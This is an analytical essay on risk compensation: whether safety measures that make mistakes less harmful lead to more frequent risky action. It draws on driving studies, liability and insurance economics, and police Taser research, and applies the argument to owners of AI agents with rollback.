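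More direct evidence of riskier driving comes from a Dutch experiment on real roads, described in ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*. When people who never normally wore seat belts put one on at the researcher's request, they drove faster, followed other cars more closely, changed lanes at higher speeds and braked later for obstacles. These were unusual drivers, and they knew they were in an experiment. The article treats risk compensation as real but still concludes that it does not cancel the benefits of protection.

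Results for other safety measures vary. In earlier work by Maheshri and Winston with Fred Mannering, riskier driving seemed to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. But newer research by Maheshri, Winston and Yidi Wu studied driver assistance systems, such as automatic emergency braking, by comparing otherwise identical cars that got the technology at different times. It found 11–14% fewer accidents of all types and about a third fewer fatal single-vehicle accidents. These figures come from actual driving, so they already include the effect of any extra carelessness.

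*Are Car Safety Systems Associated with More Speeding Violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) describes, in its literature review, one study in which bicycle helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with one on. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found that helmets reduced cyclists' injuries and found little evidence of negative effects.

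Calling risk compensation a myth would go too far. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention that criticises the concept, describes Peltzman's results as erroneous, but the offset could be above zero even if his estimate was wrong. Trammell repeats a well-known thought experiment in which governments ban seat belts and carmakers put giant metal spikes on steering wheels, pointing at the driver's chest, and people would obviously drive more carefully. He adds that studies may miss slow changes, since drivers need time to notice that fewer of their friends get hurt, and lawmakers need time to raise speed limits. A study that covers only the first few years after a rule could therefore underestimate the offset.

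### When compensation is large

James Hedlund reviewed this research in a lecture to injury prevention specialists in 2000. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Belgian road safety research centre, later included Hedlund's "compensation index" in its literature review. The main conditions under which people compensate more are that they notice the safety measure, have something to gain from taking more risk, and are free to take it.

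An energy-absorbing steering column meets the first condition poorly, because a driver may not know it is there. Drivers notice a seat belt, but most gain little by going faster, and traffic and the police limit their speed.

By contrast, Trammell reports that evidence for a large compensation effect is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, citing Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010). His explanation is that driving a little faster can significantly raise a driver's chance of winning. Danger keeps racing drivers well below the speed they would otherwise choose, so they can use any improvement in safety to go faster. Ordinary drivers are already much closer to the speed they would choose if there were no danger, and airline pilots are closer still.

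In some ways, police officers and the owners of AI agents resemble the racing driver more than the commuter. An officer knows they are carrying a Taser and may see it as a way to end a struggle quickly. The owner of a coding agent knows that rollback is on and saves time whenever the agent can act without asking. Department rules and the agent's permissions determine how freely they can use these options. The car studies are good evidence that extra use does not always cancel a safety gain, but much weaker evidence that the offset will be as small for Tasers or AI agents as it seems to be for seat belts.

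### Replacing worse options and learning from small errors

Extra use of a mild option is easier to accept if some of it replaces a harsher one, as when an officer fires a Taser instead of a gun. Suppose R errors move from the old option to the new one, while A errors happen only because the new option exists. If an error does H units of harm with the old option and h with the new one, total harm falls when

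R × (H − h) > A × h

If H is 100 and h is 5, each replaced error prevents 95 units of harm, which offsets 19 added errors, so a small amount of substitution can justify a lot of extra use.

This works only if people actually use the old option less, not just if they could. If only one in fifty errors with the new option replaces an error with the old one, that replacement prevents 95 units of harm, but the other 49 errors add 245, so total harm rises by 150. If errors with the old option do less harm than errors with the new one (H < h), even the replacements add to the harm.

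As gallbladder surgery showed, even widespread substitution may leave only part of the gain if total use also grows.

Small errors can also reduce total harm if people learn from them how to avoid large ones. For example, a company's AI agent might make 10 serious errors a year, each causing 50 units of harm, for a total of 500. If the company lets the agent practise in a sandbox, it might make 200 additional errors, each causing half a unit of harm in staff time and computing. Those errors add 100 units, so practice reduces total harm if it prevents more than 2 of the 10 serious errors. Software teams use similar reasoning when they release small changes often and quickly undo the bad ones.

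The bet fails if nobody notices the small errors, for example because software repairs them in the background, or if nobody finds their causes and changes how the agent works. It also fails if the small errors don't resemble the serious ones. The owner of an agent that has deleted many files in a sandbox may learn when it misjudges old code, but not when it will send a confidential document to the wrong person.

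## The view that it depends on who bears the harm

A rise in total harm can be worth it if the extra use brings enough benefit. Someone who lets an AI agent tidy their old code may see it break things more often once rollback makes each mistake easy to undo, but the extra tidying can outweigh the harm. If the same agent works on customers' records, the owner gets the benefit while the customers bear the harm from its mistakes. On the third view, we can't judge a safety measure by total harm alone. We also need to know whether the people who decide how often to act are the ones harmed when the action is wrong.

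### An actor who pays for every error

In the threshold model, the actor's net result improved from 50 to 100 units when the harm per error fell from 9 to 4, even though total harm rose. An actor that judges correctly and bears all the harm can't lose from such a change, because it could always carry on as before. Keeping the threshold at 10% would have brought the same 95 right actions and 5 errors, now at 4 units each, for a net result of 75. The actor moves to 20% only because that improves the result further. The same reasoning holds for any spread of cases and any drop in harm per error.

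The reasoning depends on good judgement. The actor who estimated the harm per error at 1 when it was really 4 ended up 125 units down. The reasoning also fails if the safety measure makes correct actions less valuable, because continuing as before may then bring in less than it used to.

### An actor who pays a quarter

If the actor bears only a quarter of the harm, while other people bear the rest and get none of the benefit, it counts an error as a harm of h/4. It therefore acts when the chance of being wrong is at most 1/(1 + h/4).

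| Harm per error (h) | Threshold | Errors | Total harm | Gain from right actions | Net result for the actor | Net result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 10% | 5 | 180 | 95 | 50 | −85 |
| 16 | 20% | 20 | 320 | 180 | 100 | −140 |
| 4 | 50% | 125 | 500 | 375 | 250 | −125 |
| 1 | 80% | 320 | 320 | 480 | 400 | 160 |

When a safety measure cuts the harm per error from 36 to 16, the actor does exactly what the fully responsible actor did, and its own result improves by the same amount. But total harm rises from 180 to 320, and the combined result worsens from −85 to −140.

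If cases are evenly spread and the actor bears at least half of the harm, reducing the harm per error always improves the combined result. If the actor bears less than half, reducing the harm per error from a high starting point makes the combined result worse at first. For the actor who bears a quarter, the combined result keeps getting worse until the harm per error falls to 8, and it becomes positive only below 2. A different mix of cases would change these figures.

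An actor who bears none of the harm acts in all 1,000 cases, however harmful each error is, and makes 500 errors. Total harm is 18,000 units at h = 36 and 8,000 at h = 16. The safety measure has its full effect because the actor was already acting in every case, though total harm is very high at both levels. Safety measures raise total harm when actors bear enough of the harm to respond to a reduction in it, but too little to weigh it properly. The AI developer in the dangerous valley was in this position.

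The actor's share of the benefit also matters. If an actor gets only a quarter of the benefit and bears a quarter of the harm, it chooses the same threshold as a fully responsible actor, because the two fractions cancel.

### How careful people are and how often they act

Liability law is one of the main ways to make people pay for harm to strangers. Under a negligence rule, people who cause an accident pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they pay however careful they were. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell compared the two rules by separating care from activity level. For a driver, care includes slowing down for bends, and the activity level is the number of miles driven. *Sharing Residual Liability* puts the chance of an accident about ten times higher at 10,000 miles a year than at 1,000.

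Careful drivers still hit pedestrians occasionally. Under a negligence rule they owe nothing for those accidents, so they may drive even when a trip is worth little to them. Under strict liability they must pay, so they drive only when a trip is worth more to them than the damages they can expect to owe.

In Shavell's notation, a(x, y) is the benefit a person gets from an activity at level y with care x, and l(x) is the expected harm to others per unit of activity. The result for everyone is

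W = a(x, y) − y × l(x)

Under strict liability the person pays y × l(x), so their own payoff is W, as it is for the fully responsible actor, and the choice that is best for them is best overall. Under negligence, someone who takes the required care pays nothing for the harm, so they choose y to maximise a(x, y) alone and do too much of the activity.

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives a numerical example, which we can apply to walking a dog that sometimes bites strangers. A bite does 100 units of harm, and a leash lowers the chance of a bite from 15% to 10% per walk. Using the leash gives the owner 3 units of trouble and prevents 5 units of expected harm, so it is worthwhile.

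| Walks, with leash | Owner's pleasure | Trouble of using the leash | Expected harm to strangers | Result for the owner under negligence | Result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 3 | 10 | 37 | 27 |
| 2 | 60 | 6 | 20 | 54 | 34 |
| 3 | 69 | 9 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 71 | 12 | 40 | 59 | 19 |

Two walks are best for everyone combined, and a strictly liable owner takes two. Under negligence, the owner uses the leash but takes a third walk, which gives the owner 9 units of pleasure and 3 of trouble, and exposes strangers to 10 units of expected harm. With no liability, the owner leaves the leash at home and takes four walks, and the total expected harm is 60.

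Shavell doesn't consider what happens if bites become less harmful. Suppose, in the same example, that a bite now does 50 units of harm. The leash then prevents only 2.5 units of expected harm and still costs 3, so it is no longer worthwhile. Shavell argues that courts roughly weigh the risk against the burden of a precaution when they decide what care to require. If so, they would stop requiring the leash.

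| Rule | Walks | Expected harm | Result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 2, then 3 | 20, then 22.5 | 34, then 46.5 |
| Negligence | 3, then 4 | 30, then 30 | 30, then 41 |
| No liability | 4, then 4 | 60, then 30 | 11, then 41 |

Total harm rises only under strict liability, which still gives the best overall result both before and after each bite becomes less harmful. Under negligence, the owner stops using the leash and adds a walk, which doubles the expected number of bites and exactly cancels the reduction in harm per bite. The overall result still improves, but the owner gets all of the improvement, while strangers suffer as much as before and receive no compensation.

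A legal standard of care can itself contribute to risk compensation. If AI errors become easier to undo, a court might reasonably decide that an owner no longer has to check each action, and the owner may then also let the agent act more often.

### Where strict liability falls short

Victims also choose how much risk to take. If pedestrians can expect full compensation as long as they take reasonable care, they have too little reason to avoid walking along busy roads. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the harm and on each side's care can lead both drivers and pedestrians to choose the right amount of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. He advises choosing strict liability where controlling the injurer's activity matters more than controlling the victim's. In principle, a tax on driving combined with a negligence rule could lead both sides to the right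 amount.

This limit matters less when victims don't know they are at risk. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, gives the examples of a patient whose doctor uses AI to read scans without telling them, and a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car. Leaving the loss with these victims wouldn't make anyone more careful, so Herbosch would give them a claim against both the developer and the deployer (the person or company that uses the AI).

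A developer's liability restrains use only if its cost reaches the person who decides how often to use the system. In Shavell's example of taxis, strict liability raises fares to cover expected injuries to pedestrians, so people take fewer rides. The price of a power lawn mower may also include the expected cost of injuries to buyers, but the buyer pays that price once, however often they mow. An AI agent with a flat monthly fee is more like the mower, and one that charges for every action is more like the taxi.

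Injurers may also have too little money to pay for the harm they do. Suppose an error does 36 units of harm but the actor owns only 9. It sets its threshold at 10%, like the actor who bears a quarter of the harm. If the harm per error falls to 16, it still stands to lose only 9, so it keeps the same threshold, and total harm falls from 180 to 80. A limit on what injurers can pay therefore makes them reckless, but it may also stop them from taking more risk when a safety measure makes errors less harmful. It also leaves them with no reason to pay for such a measure themselves.

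Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, uses this problem to argue against strict liability for AI catastrophes. Suppose a developer with less than a trillion dollars can release a model in one of two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but a disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the less harmful release might persuade a jury that the developer was careful, in which case it would owe nothing.

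### Activity levels in the debate over AI liability

Most of the recent debate is about whether courts should hold AI developers strictly liable. Herbosch repeats Shavell's warning that negligence may not limit excessive activity. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil made a similar case for strict liability in July 2026. He argued that a negligence finding depends on identifying a precaution someone should have taken, and that no such precaution exists for some dangerous AI behaviour.

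Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk can itself be careless. Courts already accept this kind of claim in other fields. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan accepts that few judges would let a jury find a truck driver negligent for taking a longer, prettier route, but thinks social norms don't give AI developers the same freedom.

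This seems a good answer for one large decision, such as releasing a powerful model, but it's much less convincing for an agent that makes thousands of small, mostly reversible changes a day. Each change is like taking the prettier route, a slightly risky choice that no court would examine individually. Shavell says courts usually leave activity levels alone because they would need to know both how much people benefit from an activity and how often they did it. An agent's logs could show how often it acted, but a court would still struggle to say how many changes are too many.

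Strict liability probably won't cover these cases either. Shavell's *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) says that courts generally apply it only to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell thinks requiring the activity to be uncommon is a mistake, but even without that requirement, AI uses whose errors are small would often not be dangerous enough to qualify. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American "strict products liability", despite its name, has drifted towards negligence for faulty designs and missing warnings, although true strict liability remains possible for AI.

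Victims of small errors may also not find it worthwhile to sue. For example, the fully responsible actor at h = 9 has a net result of 50. If a safety measure cuts the harm per error to 1 and victims therefore stop claiming, the actor no longer pays for any harm and acts in all 1,000 cases. It makes 500 errors, and the 500 units of harm cancel the 500 units of benefit, so the net result for everyone together falls from 50 to 0. Lost customers or a bad reputation might still restrain the actor, but only if people notice the errors.

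Lawmakers may also split the cost between several parties. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that a 2026 Colorado law divides fault between AI developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame. The law applies to discrimination cases in which an automated system materially influenced an important decision about someone. If the deployer decides how often to use the system but expects to pay only a small part of the damages, it is in much the same position as the actor who pays a quarter, unless the developer passes on its own part through the price of each use.

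Making the deployer pay more doesn't always help. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) modeled AI systems that produce false information in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, and found that operator liability can be desirable only if it leads operators to monitor the system. Making actors pay for all the harm can also discourage useful work when other people get much of the benefit. Herbosch gives the example of AI tools for drug research, which may help future patients while today's patients suffer from the errors. Lowering the liability would leave victims with more of the loss, so Herbosch suggests that compulsory insurance or public subsidies could cover part of that loss.

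### Insurance and moral hazard

Insurance lets someone who is legally responsible for all the harm avoid paying for most of it. Suppose the fully responsible actor at h = 9 buys a policy that pays everything above the first unit of each loss. An error now costs the actor 1 unit, so its threshold rises from 10% to 50% and its errors rise from 5 to 125. If the insurer had set the premium at 40 units because it expected to pay 8 units for each of 5 errors, it would pay out 1,000 units instead.

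Insurance can make customers less careful, so insurers have good reason to watch what their customers do. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists their methods, which include charging riskier customers more, monitoring customers, making them bear part of each loss, and refusing cover to those who don't follow safety standards. These methods can reduce harm overall if their effect outweighs this moral hazard. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research.

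Compulsory insurance could also help with developers who can't pay for a disaster. A company with few assets may ignore a loss far beyond its means, but it has to pay its premium every year, and it can lower the premium by becoming safer. Trout cites research on environmental damage in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes. For AI, Trout recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, preferably through a specialised insurer that the main developers own jointly.

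Trout sees much less scope for insurers to improve safety where losses are small or fall on a company's own customers, because market pressure already gives companies some reason to prevent those losses. Many of the errors that undo functions make less harmful are of this kind. Trout also concentrates on how much care companies take, and suggests that better activity levels will often follow. That may be too hopeful, since an insurer could require excellent rollback and still charge the same premium whether an agent acts a hundred times a day or a million. To restrain use, the premium would have to rise with the number of actions.

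Safety can also make people outside the contract less careful. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) models roads that self-driving cars share with human drivers. The human drivers could become less careful if they thought the self-driving cars had made the roads safer. How well the whole system worked depended heavily on how the law divided losses.

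### Harm to people who never agreed to it

Everything so far adds one person's gains to another person's losses. Someone whose records an agent has corrupted may reasonably object that its owner's profit does not compensate them. In the table for the actor who bears a quarter of the harm, as h falls from 36 to 1, the combined result improves from −85 to 160, but other people's losses rise from 135 to 240 units. Making each error less harmful has left these people worse off, and they never agreed to it.

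Shavell recognizes that adding up gains and losses leaves out who bears the harm. He sets distribution aside mainly because governments can correct it through taxes and benefits. But a tax change that helps poorer people in general won't compensate the particular cyclist injured by a car. Shavell also leaves out corrective justice, the idea that wrongdoers should compensate their victims, though he accepts that many people care about it.

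Strict liability partly answers the objection because victims get paid, and full payment would in theory leave them no worse off. But they have to notice the harm, prove who caused it and wait for the money, and no payment can compensate a person for their own death. Compensating victims afterwards also doesn't mean they agreed to the risk.

Agreement may matter less when people expose each other to similar risks, as two drivers on the same road do. The legal theorist George Fletcher argued in 1972 that strict liability should apply when one side imposes a risk that the other doesn't impose in return. An AI agent that works on strangers' accounts seems to fit that description. A hospital that lets AI read scans without telling its patients may fit it too, though those patients may also get better care.

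Ramakrishnan thinks courts may sometimes deny compensation to avoid suppressing an activity that benefits many other people. But he objects to putting an injured person with a strong claim through a longer and more expensive lawsuit merely because it might uncover useful information about a developer's conduct. That would use the victim for other people's benefit a second time.

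## Did police use force more often once they had Tasers?

Police use of Tasers is a good test of the third view because a mistake harms the suspect far more than the officer. The suspect gets an electric shock and falls, while the officer risks a complaint, a lawsuit or a bad conscience, all of which are less likely when the mistake leaves puncture marks instead of a bullet wound. If the threshold model is right, officers with Tasers should use force in some encounters where they used to hold back.

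### The "lazy cop" hypothesis

In 2010 the policing researchers Alpert and Dunham used the term "lazy cop syndrome" for one version of this, in which an officer who could have talked someone into handcuffs uses a Taser because it is quicker. In *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, Ba and Grogger (2018) give a simple model of how this could happen. In their model, an officer making an arrest weighs the time it will take against the risks of getting hurt, hurting the suspect and being disciplined. Without a Taser, the officer talks to people who barely resist, grabs those who resist more and shoots only in the most dangerous cases.

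A Taser can replace any of these. It is less likely than a gun to kill the suspect or lead to a charge of excessive force. It also lets the officer avoid wrestling with the suspect. In Chicago, where Ba and Grogger tested the model, police got hurt in 16.5% of incidents involving Tasers, compared with 26% of those involving intermediate force, such as pepper spray or dogs, and 53.6% of those involving major force, such as punches and batons. A Taser may also end an encounter sooner than talking would.

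Tasers increase how often police use force only when officers use them instead of talking, but using them instead of milder force may also leave suspects worse off. In Chicago, suspects got hurt in 36.9% of Taser incidents and 22.3% of intermediate-force incidents, though officers may have used the two on different kinds of people.

### Tasers for Chicago's patrol officers

Chicago's police department bought its first Tasers in 2004 and gave them only to sergeants and field training officers. In March 2010 it issued about 400 to patrol officers, aiming to put one in every patrol car. Ba and Grogger obtained the reports that officers filed after using force through freedom of information requests. The reports covered 36,112 incidents from 2005 to 2015, none involving juvenile suspects. Ba and Grogger classified each incident by the most serious force used, so a struggle that ended with a Taser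 counts as a Taser incident.

The table gives monthly averages per 100 officers. "Sergeants" here includes the field training officers.

| Incidents per 100 officers a month | Jan 2005 to Feb 2010 | Mar 2010 to Aug 2012 | Sep 2012 to Dec 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers, all force | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Patrol officers, Taser | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Patrol officers, suspect injured | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
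| Patrol officers, officer injured | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Sergeants, all force | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |
| Sergeants, Taser | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

After patrol officers got Tasers, their use of force rose by 20%. Taser incidents and total force both rose by 0.53, while all other force stayed at 2.57, so on these raw figures officers did not use Tasers in place of other force. From September 2012, after the department had retrained its officers, Taser incidents fell by about half and total force almost returned to its old level.

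But force might have risen after 2010 anyway, for example because of more violent crime. To allow for this, Ba and Grogger compared patrol officers with sergeants, who had Tasers throughout. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among sergeants from the change among patrol officers. In the first period after March 2010, force rose by 0.53 among patrol officers and by 0.25 among sergeants, so the estimated effect of giving patrol officers Tasers is about 0.28.

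| Estimated effect on incidents per 100 officers a month (standard error) | Mar 2010 to Aug 2012 | Sep 2012 to Dec 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| All force | +0.277 (0.168) | −0.378 (0.153) |
| Taser | +0.518 (0.067) | +0.511 (0.061) |
| Minor force | −0.064 (0.036) | −0.102 (0.032) |
| Intermediate force | −0.143 (0.086) | −0.516 (0.078) |
| Major force | −0.023 (0.042) | −0.139 (0.038) |
| Firearms | +0.021 (0.015) | −0.016 (0.014) |
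| Suspect injured | +0.072 (0.057) | −0.085 (0.052) |
| Officer injured | −0.080 (0.055) | −0.225 (0.050) |

The standard error shows how far an estimate might be off by chance, and an estimate less than about twice its standard error is weak evidence of any effect. The estimated first-period increase in all force, about 11% of the earlier level, is a little less than twice its standard error. The data are consistent with anything from a 2% fall to a 23% rise.

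If the first-period estimates are right, slightly more than half of the new Taser incidents were additional uses of force, and the rest replaced other force, mostly minor and intermediate. This is roughly what the "lazy cop" hypothesis predicts, though the evidence for each of these changes is also weak.

Supporters of Tasers often hope that they will replace guns. Chicago's records include 733 firearm incidents, many more than earlier studies had, and show no significant change in their frequency in either period. But these incidents were so rare, at about 0.05 per 100 patrol officers a month, that the second-period estimate is compatible with anything from a very large fall to a modest rise.

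Ba and Grogger also describe a training exercise in which Sousa and colleagues gave Tasers to 32 officers and compared them with 32 officers who had only their usual weapons. Facing a potentially lethal threat, 17 of the officers without Tasers used their guns, but only 7 of those with Tasers did. So officers will sometimes use a Taser instead of a gun, at least when they know nobody will die. Taylor and colleagues compared real police agencies and found no significant effect on firearm use, but their study seems to have included only about 100 firearm incidents.

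### Injuries in Chicago

The share of patrol officers' incidents that injured a suspect hardly changed, from 26% before March 2010 to 25% in both later periods. Without a drop in harm per use to offset extra use, total injuries should rise roughly in line with incidents. Incidents with an injured suspect rose by 15% in the first of those periods. After subtracting the change among sergeants, the estimated rise is 11%, with an uncertainty range from a 6% fall to a 27% rise. In the second period, the estimate is a fall of about 11%, which is also not clearly different from zero.

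Before March 2010, 32% of patrol officers' incidents left an officer injured, compared with 25% afterwards. The fall in the number of these incidents was statistically clear only after the retraining. Tasers therefore made officers somewhat safer, but Ba and Grogger detected no safety gain for suspects. People who hold the third view worry about this kind of uneven benefit.

These figures count incidents with at least one injury and don't measure severity. The department recorded how bad suspects' injuries were but withheld that information because it was medical. If Tasers replaced some broken bones with bruises, suspects were better off even though the number of injuries stayed the same. The figures also measure harm per use rather than harm per error.

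Tasers also did not noticeably change whom police used force against. In all three periods, about three-quarters of patrol officers' incidents involved at least one Black suspect.

### How far the sergeants can stand in for patrol officers

Patrol officers used slightly more force in the second period than before they had Tasers, 2.63 incidents a month compared with 2.59. That period's estimate still shows a fall of about 15%, but only because the sergeants' use of force rose more, from 1.62 to 2.03. If the cause of that rise would also have affected patrol officers, then Tasers, together with the retraining, kept their use of force lower than it would otherwise have been. If the cause was something that affected only sergeants, such as a change in their duties or in how fully they reported, there was no reduction.

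The retraining may also have changed what the sergeants did. Between the first and second periods, their Taser incidents fell by 0.29 a month and their intermediate-force incidents rose by 0.29. They may have gone back to pepper spray and similar methods. That would exaggerate the estimated fall in intermediate force among patrol officers, because the method treats the sergeants' increase as one that patrol officers would also have had. Such a switch wouldn't explain the fall in total force, since it leaves the sergeants' total unchanged.

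The result for the first period depends on whether the comparison uses absolute numbers or percentages. Force rose by 20% among patrol officers and by 15% among sergeants, so in percentage terms Tasers added only about 4%. Ba and Grogger prefer absolute numbers because the two groups' trends before 2010 were similar when measured that way. Only one of 13 tests found a significant difference, compared with seven of 13 when they used percentages. This is a sensible reason, although similar trends before 2010 don't guarantee similar trends afterwards. They also report that most of the percentage estimates pointed in the same direction.

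Another difficulty is that patrol officers without Tasers could call a sergeant who had one. Ba and Grogger therefore counted only incidents that sergeants handled without patrol officers. When they included joint incidents in the comparison group, every estimate was lower, so the rise in force in the first period was smaller, if there was one at all.

Their solution leaves some of the problem in place, because the patrol figures include only incidents without a sergeant. Suppose two patrol officers in 2009 called a sergeant, who fired a Taser at a man. That incident would be in neither group. In 2011 the two officers would probably have used their own Taser, and the incident would count as theirs. Recorded force by patrol officers would then rise, even though the man would have been shocked either way.

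Reporting rules could also make it look as if officers used force more often. Officers had to report every Taser incident, but they had to report minor force, such as a painful hold, only if the suspect was injured or claimed to be. An officer who used a Taser instead of an armlock could therefore add an incident to the records, even though he would have used force on that suspect anyway. The suspect might still be worse off, but the officer would not have become more willing to use force.

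Together, the first-period figures are moderate evidence that Tasers led Chicago's patrol officers to use recorded force more often. The size of the increase is very uncertain, and some of it may come from how the department and the researchers counted. The later fall is much weaker evidence that Tasers reduce the use of force.

### New weapons and retraining in 2012

The drop in Taser use itself is much clearer. In late 2012 it fell by 53% among patrol officers and by 45% among sergeants. The department had recently bought a new model of Taser and required every officer who used one to get certified on it.

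The manufacturer had changed its training materials since patrol officers first got the weapon. The 2010 version added information about risks to the heart, breathing and metabolism, and described groups at higher risk. The 2011 version added constitutional limits on force and officers' personal liability for using too much of it. An officer who learned this would expect a mistake to do more harm to the suspect and to the officer's own career. In the threshold model, such an officer should require stronger grounds before firing.

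The warning about liability may have mattered because officers had little reason to expect an outside investigation. Chicago's oversight agency was short of resources, and from 2009 it chose to investigate Taser incidents only if they involved a serious injury or death, a minor, or someone aged 65 or over. A mistake that didn't seriously injure an adult under 65 would usually go no further than the officer's supervisor.

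But we can't tell from these data whether the training caused the drop. Patrol officers and sergeants all got the new weapon and the new training together, so no group had one without the other. Officers may have liked the new model less, or something else in Chicago may have changed at the time. A temporary shortage of certified officers is a less likely explanation, because Taser use stayed lower on average through 2015. Ba and Grogger conclude only that training "appears to matter" and suggest comparing different kinds of training more systematically.

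### The City of London trial

Chicago chose which officers got Tasers and when, so Ba and Grogger had to estimate what would have happened otherwise. A randomised trial avoids most of this difficulty. Ariel, Lawes and colleagues ran one for *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"* (2019) with the City of London Police, a small force in London's main financial district. According to the University of Cambridge, where Ariel worked, the researchers randomly assigned a Taser-carrying officer to 400 frontline shifts between June 2016 and June 2017 and compared these with 400 shifts without Tasers. The study covered 5,981 incidents.

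Officers carrying Tasers used force 48% more often than officers on shifts without Tasers. Officers who worked the same shifts as the Taser carriers but had no Tasers themselves used force 19% more often. Across the whole police force, the increase was 23%.

This increase is weaker support than it first appears for the view that a less harmful weapon lowers officers' standards for using it. Officers drew a Taser only nine times in the whole study and fired it only twice, so almost all the extra force must have been of other kinds, which in this study ranged from handcuffing and restraint to irritant spray. The Taser had not made a mistaken handcuffing any less harmful, so under the threshold model, officers had no direct reason to handcuff more people.

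Ariel and colleagues think that some suspects saw the Taser as a threat and became aggressive, and that officers responded with more force. The psychologist Leonard Berkowitz first reported this kind of "weapons effect" in 1967, in a laboratory experiment where people gave electric shocks with a rifle in view. It would explain why fellow officers without Tasers also used more force, since they were dealing with the same angry people. Ariel adds that neither complaints nor injuries to suspects increased, which suggests that the police weren't starting the trouble.

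Some of this evidence is weak. Officers suffered six assaults on Taser shifts and three on the others. Ariel and colleagues consider the doubling important because assaults on police are rare. But if assaults were equally likely on both kinds of shift, nine assaults would split at least this unevenly about half the time. The fall in complaints, from nine to five, could easily be due to chance too.

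The trial also can't rule out another explanation, that an officer with a Taser, or with a colleague who has one, may feel safe enough to step closer and grab someone sooner. That would be risk compensation, but in response to protection for the officer, not the suspect. Ariel accepts that the study doesn't show how officers made their decisions.

The researchers suggest keeping Tasers out of sight, which would help to separate the two explanations. A hidden Taser can't provoke a suspect who doesn't know it is there, but it can still make the officer carrying it bolder. If force fell when officers hid their Tasers, provocation would be the better explanation. Lawes, a co-author and a chief superintendent in the City force, said that the force was considering a different holster or position for the weapon and had added the findings to its training.

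The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, questioned the results. PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research* reports its objection that the City force has fewer than 700 officers, few of them on the front line, while other forces deal with several thousand incidents a day. These differences are a good reason to doubt that the increase would be 48% elsewhere. People in a financial district may react differently to a Taser from people in a housing estate or a small town. The differences are a weaker reason to doubt that force rose in the City itself, because a year of incidents can be enough to detect a large change in something as common as handcuffing.

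The trial is therefore the best evidence here that introducing Tasers caused police to use more force, though it does little to show that officers accepted weaker grounds for force because their mistakes had become less harmful. If provocation explains the increase, some of the extra force may not have been mistaken, since officers may have had good reason to restrain a person who had become violent. The public would still be worse off than if the confrontation had never escalated.

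### Counts before and after Tasers

Ba and Grogger collected three American counts from earlier studies, none of which had a comparison group. The Washington State Patrol's uses of force rose 74%, from 269 in 2005, the year before it adopted Tasers, to 469 in 2007, the year after. In Orlando, Florida, monthly incidents also rose sharply after police got Tasers. In Austin, Texas, the figures fell, but it isn't clear whether they count incidents or the officers involved. If they count officers, the fall could simply mean that fewer officers took part in each incident.

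The researchers who published these counts did not claim that Tasers caused the changes. A rise in crime, more violence in local drug markets, or better reporting could also have caused them.

Recorded use of force by police rose about as much in New Zealand as in Washington without the arrival of Tasers, so a rise that large doesn't need a new weapon to explain it. The Rotorua Daily Post reported 4,398 incidents in 2018 and 4,860 in 2019, and the New Zealand Police Association, the officers' union, reported 7,741 for 2024, a 76% rise in six years. New Zealand police already had Tasers in 2017, when officers in the Whanganui area showed them 31 times and fired them four times, according to the Whanganui Chronicle.

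The increase in New Zealand has at least paused. There were 17 fewer use-of-force incidents in 2024 than in 2023, even though police had slightly more dealings with the public (New Zealand Police, *2024 Tactical Options Report released*, 2025). They used force in about 0.3% of roughly 2.6 million interactions.

### Drawing and firing

In England and Wales, the number of times police used Tasers roughly doubled between the year to March 2018 and the year to March 2021, from about 17,000 to about 34,500. These figures include drawing and aiming as well as firing. The Home Office attributes the rise to more trained officers, more Tasers and better recording. If twice as many officers carried Tasers, the total would double even if each officer used theirs no more often than before. The national totals alone can't show whether that happened. Researchers also can't simply compare them with figures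 from before April 2017, because the recording methods changed, according to the Home Office's *Police use of force statistics*.

Total Taser use has been stable since 2021. In the year to March 2025, officers filed 2,557 reports of discharging a Taser and 30,262 of using one without discharging it. Another 602 reports lacked this detail. Discharges fell by 100 (4%) from the year before, while uses without a discharge rose by 0.8%. Reports of all kinds of force rose by 9%, which the Home Office thinks was probably due to better recording.

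Many of the uses without a discharge may have prevented a struggle. Others may have frightened people who would have cooperated anyway, and the statistics don't separate the two. Officers listed a suspect's possession of a weapon as a factor in 65% of reports involving less-lethal weapons, nearly all of which were Tasers. So in most cases, officers seem to have been responding to what they saw as a serious danger.

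In the year to March 2025, 22% of reports of a Taser discharge involved more than one firing, and 10% involved a shock longer than the standard five seconds. Both shares were slightly higher than the year before, but one year's change isn't enough to establish a trend. A second shock may be necessary if the first fails, so these figures don't show how many repeated shocks were mistakes.

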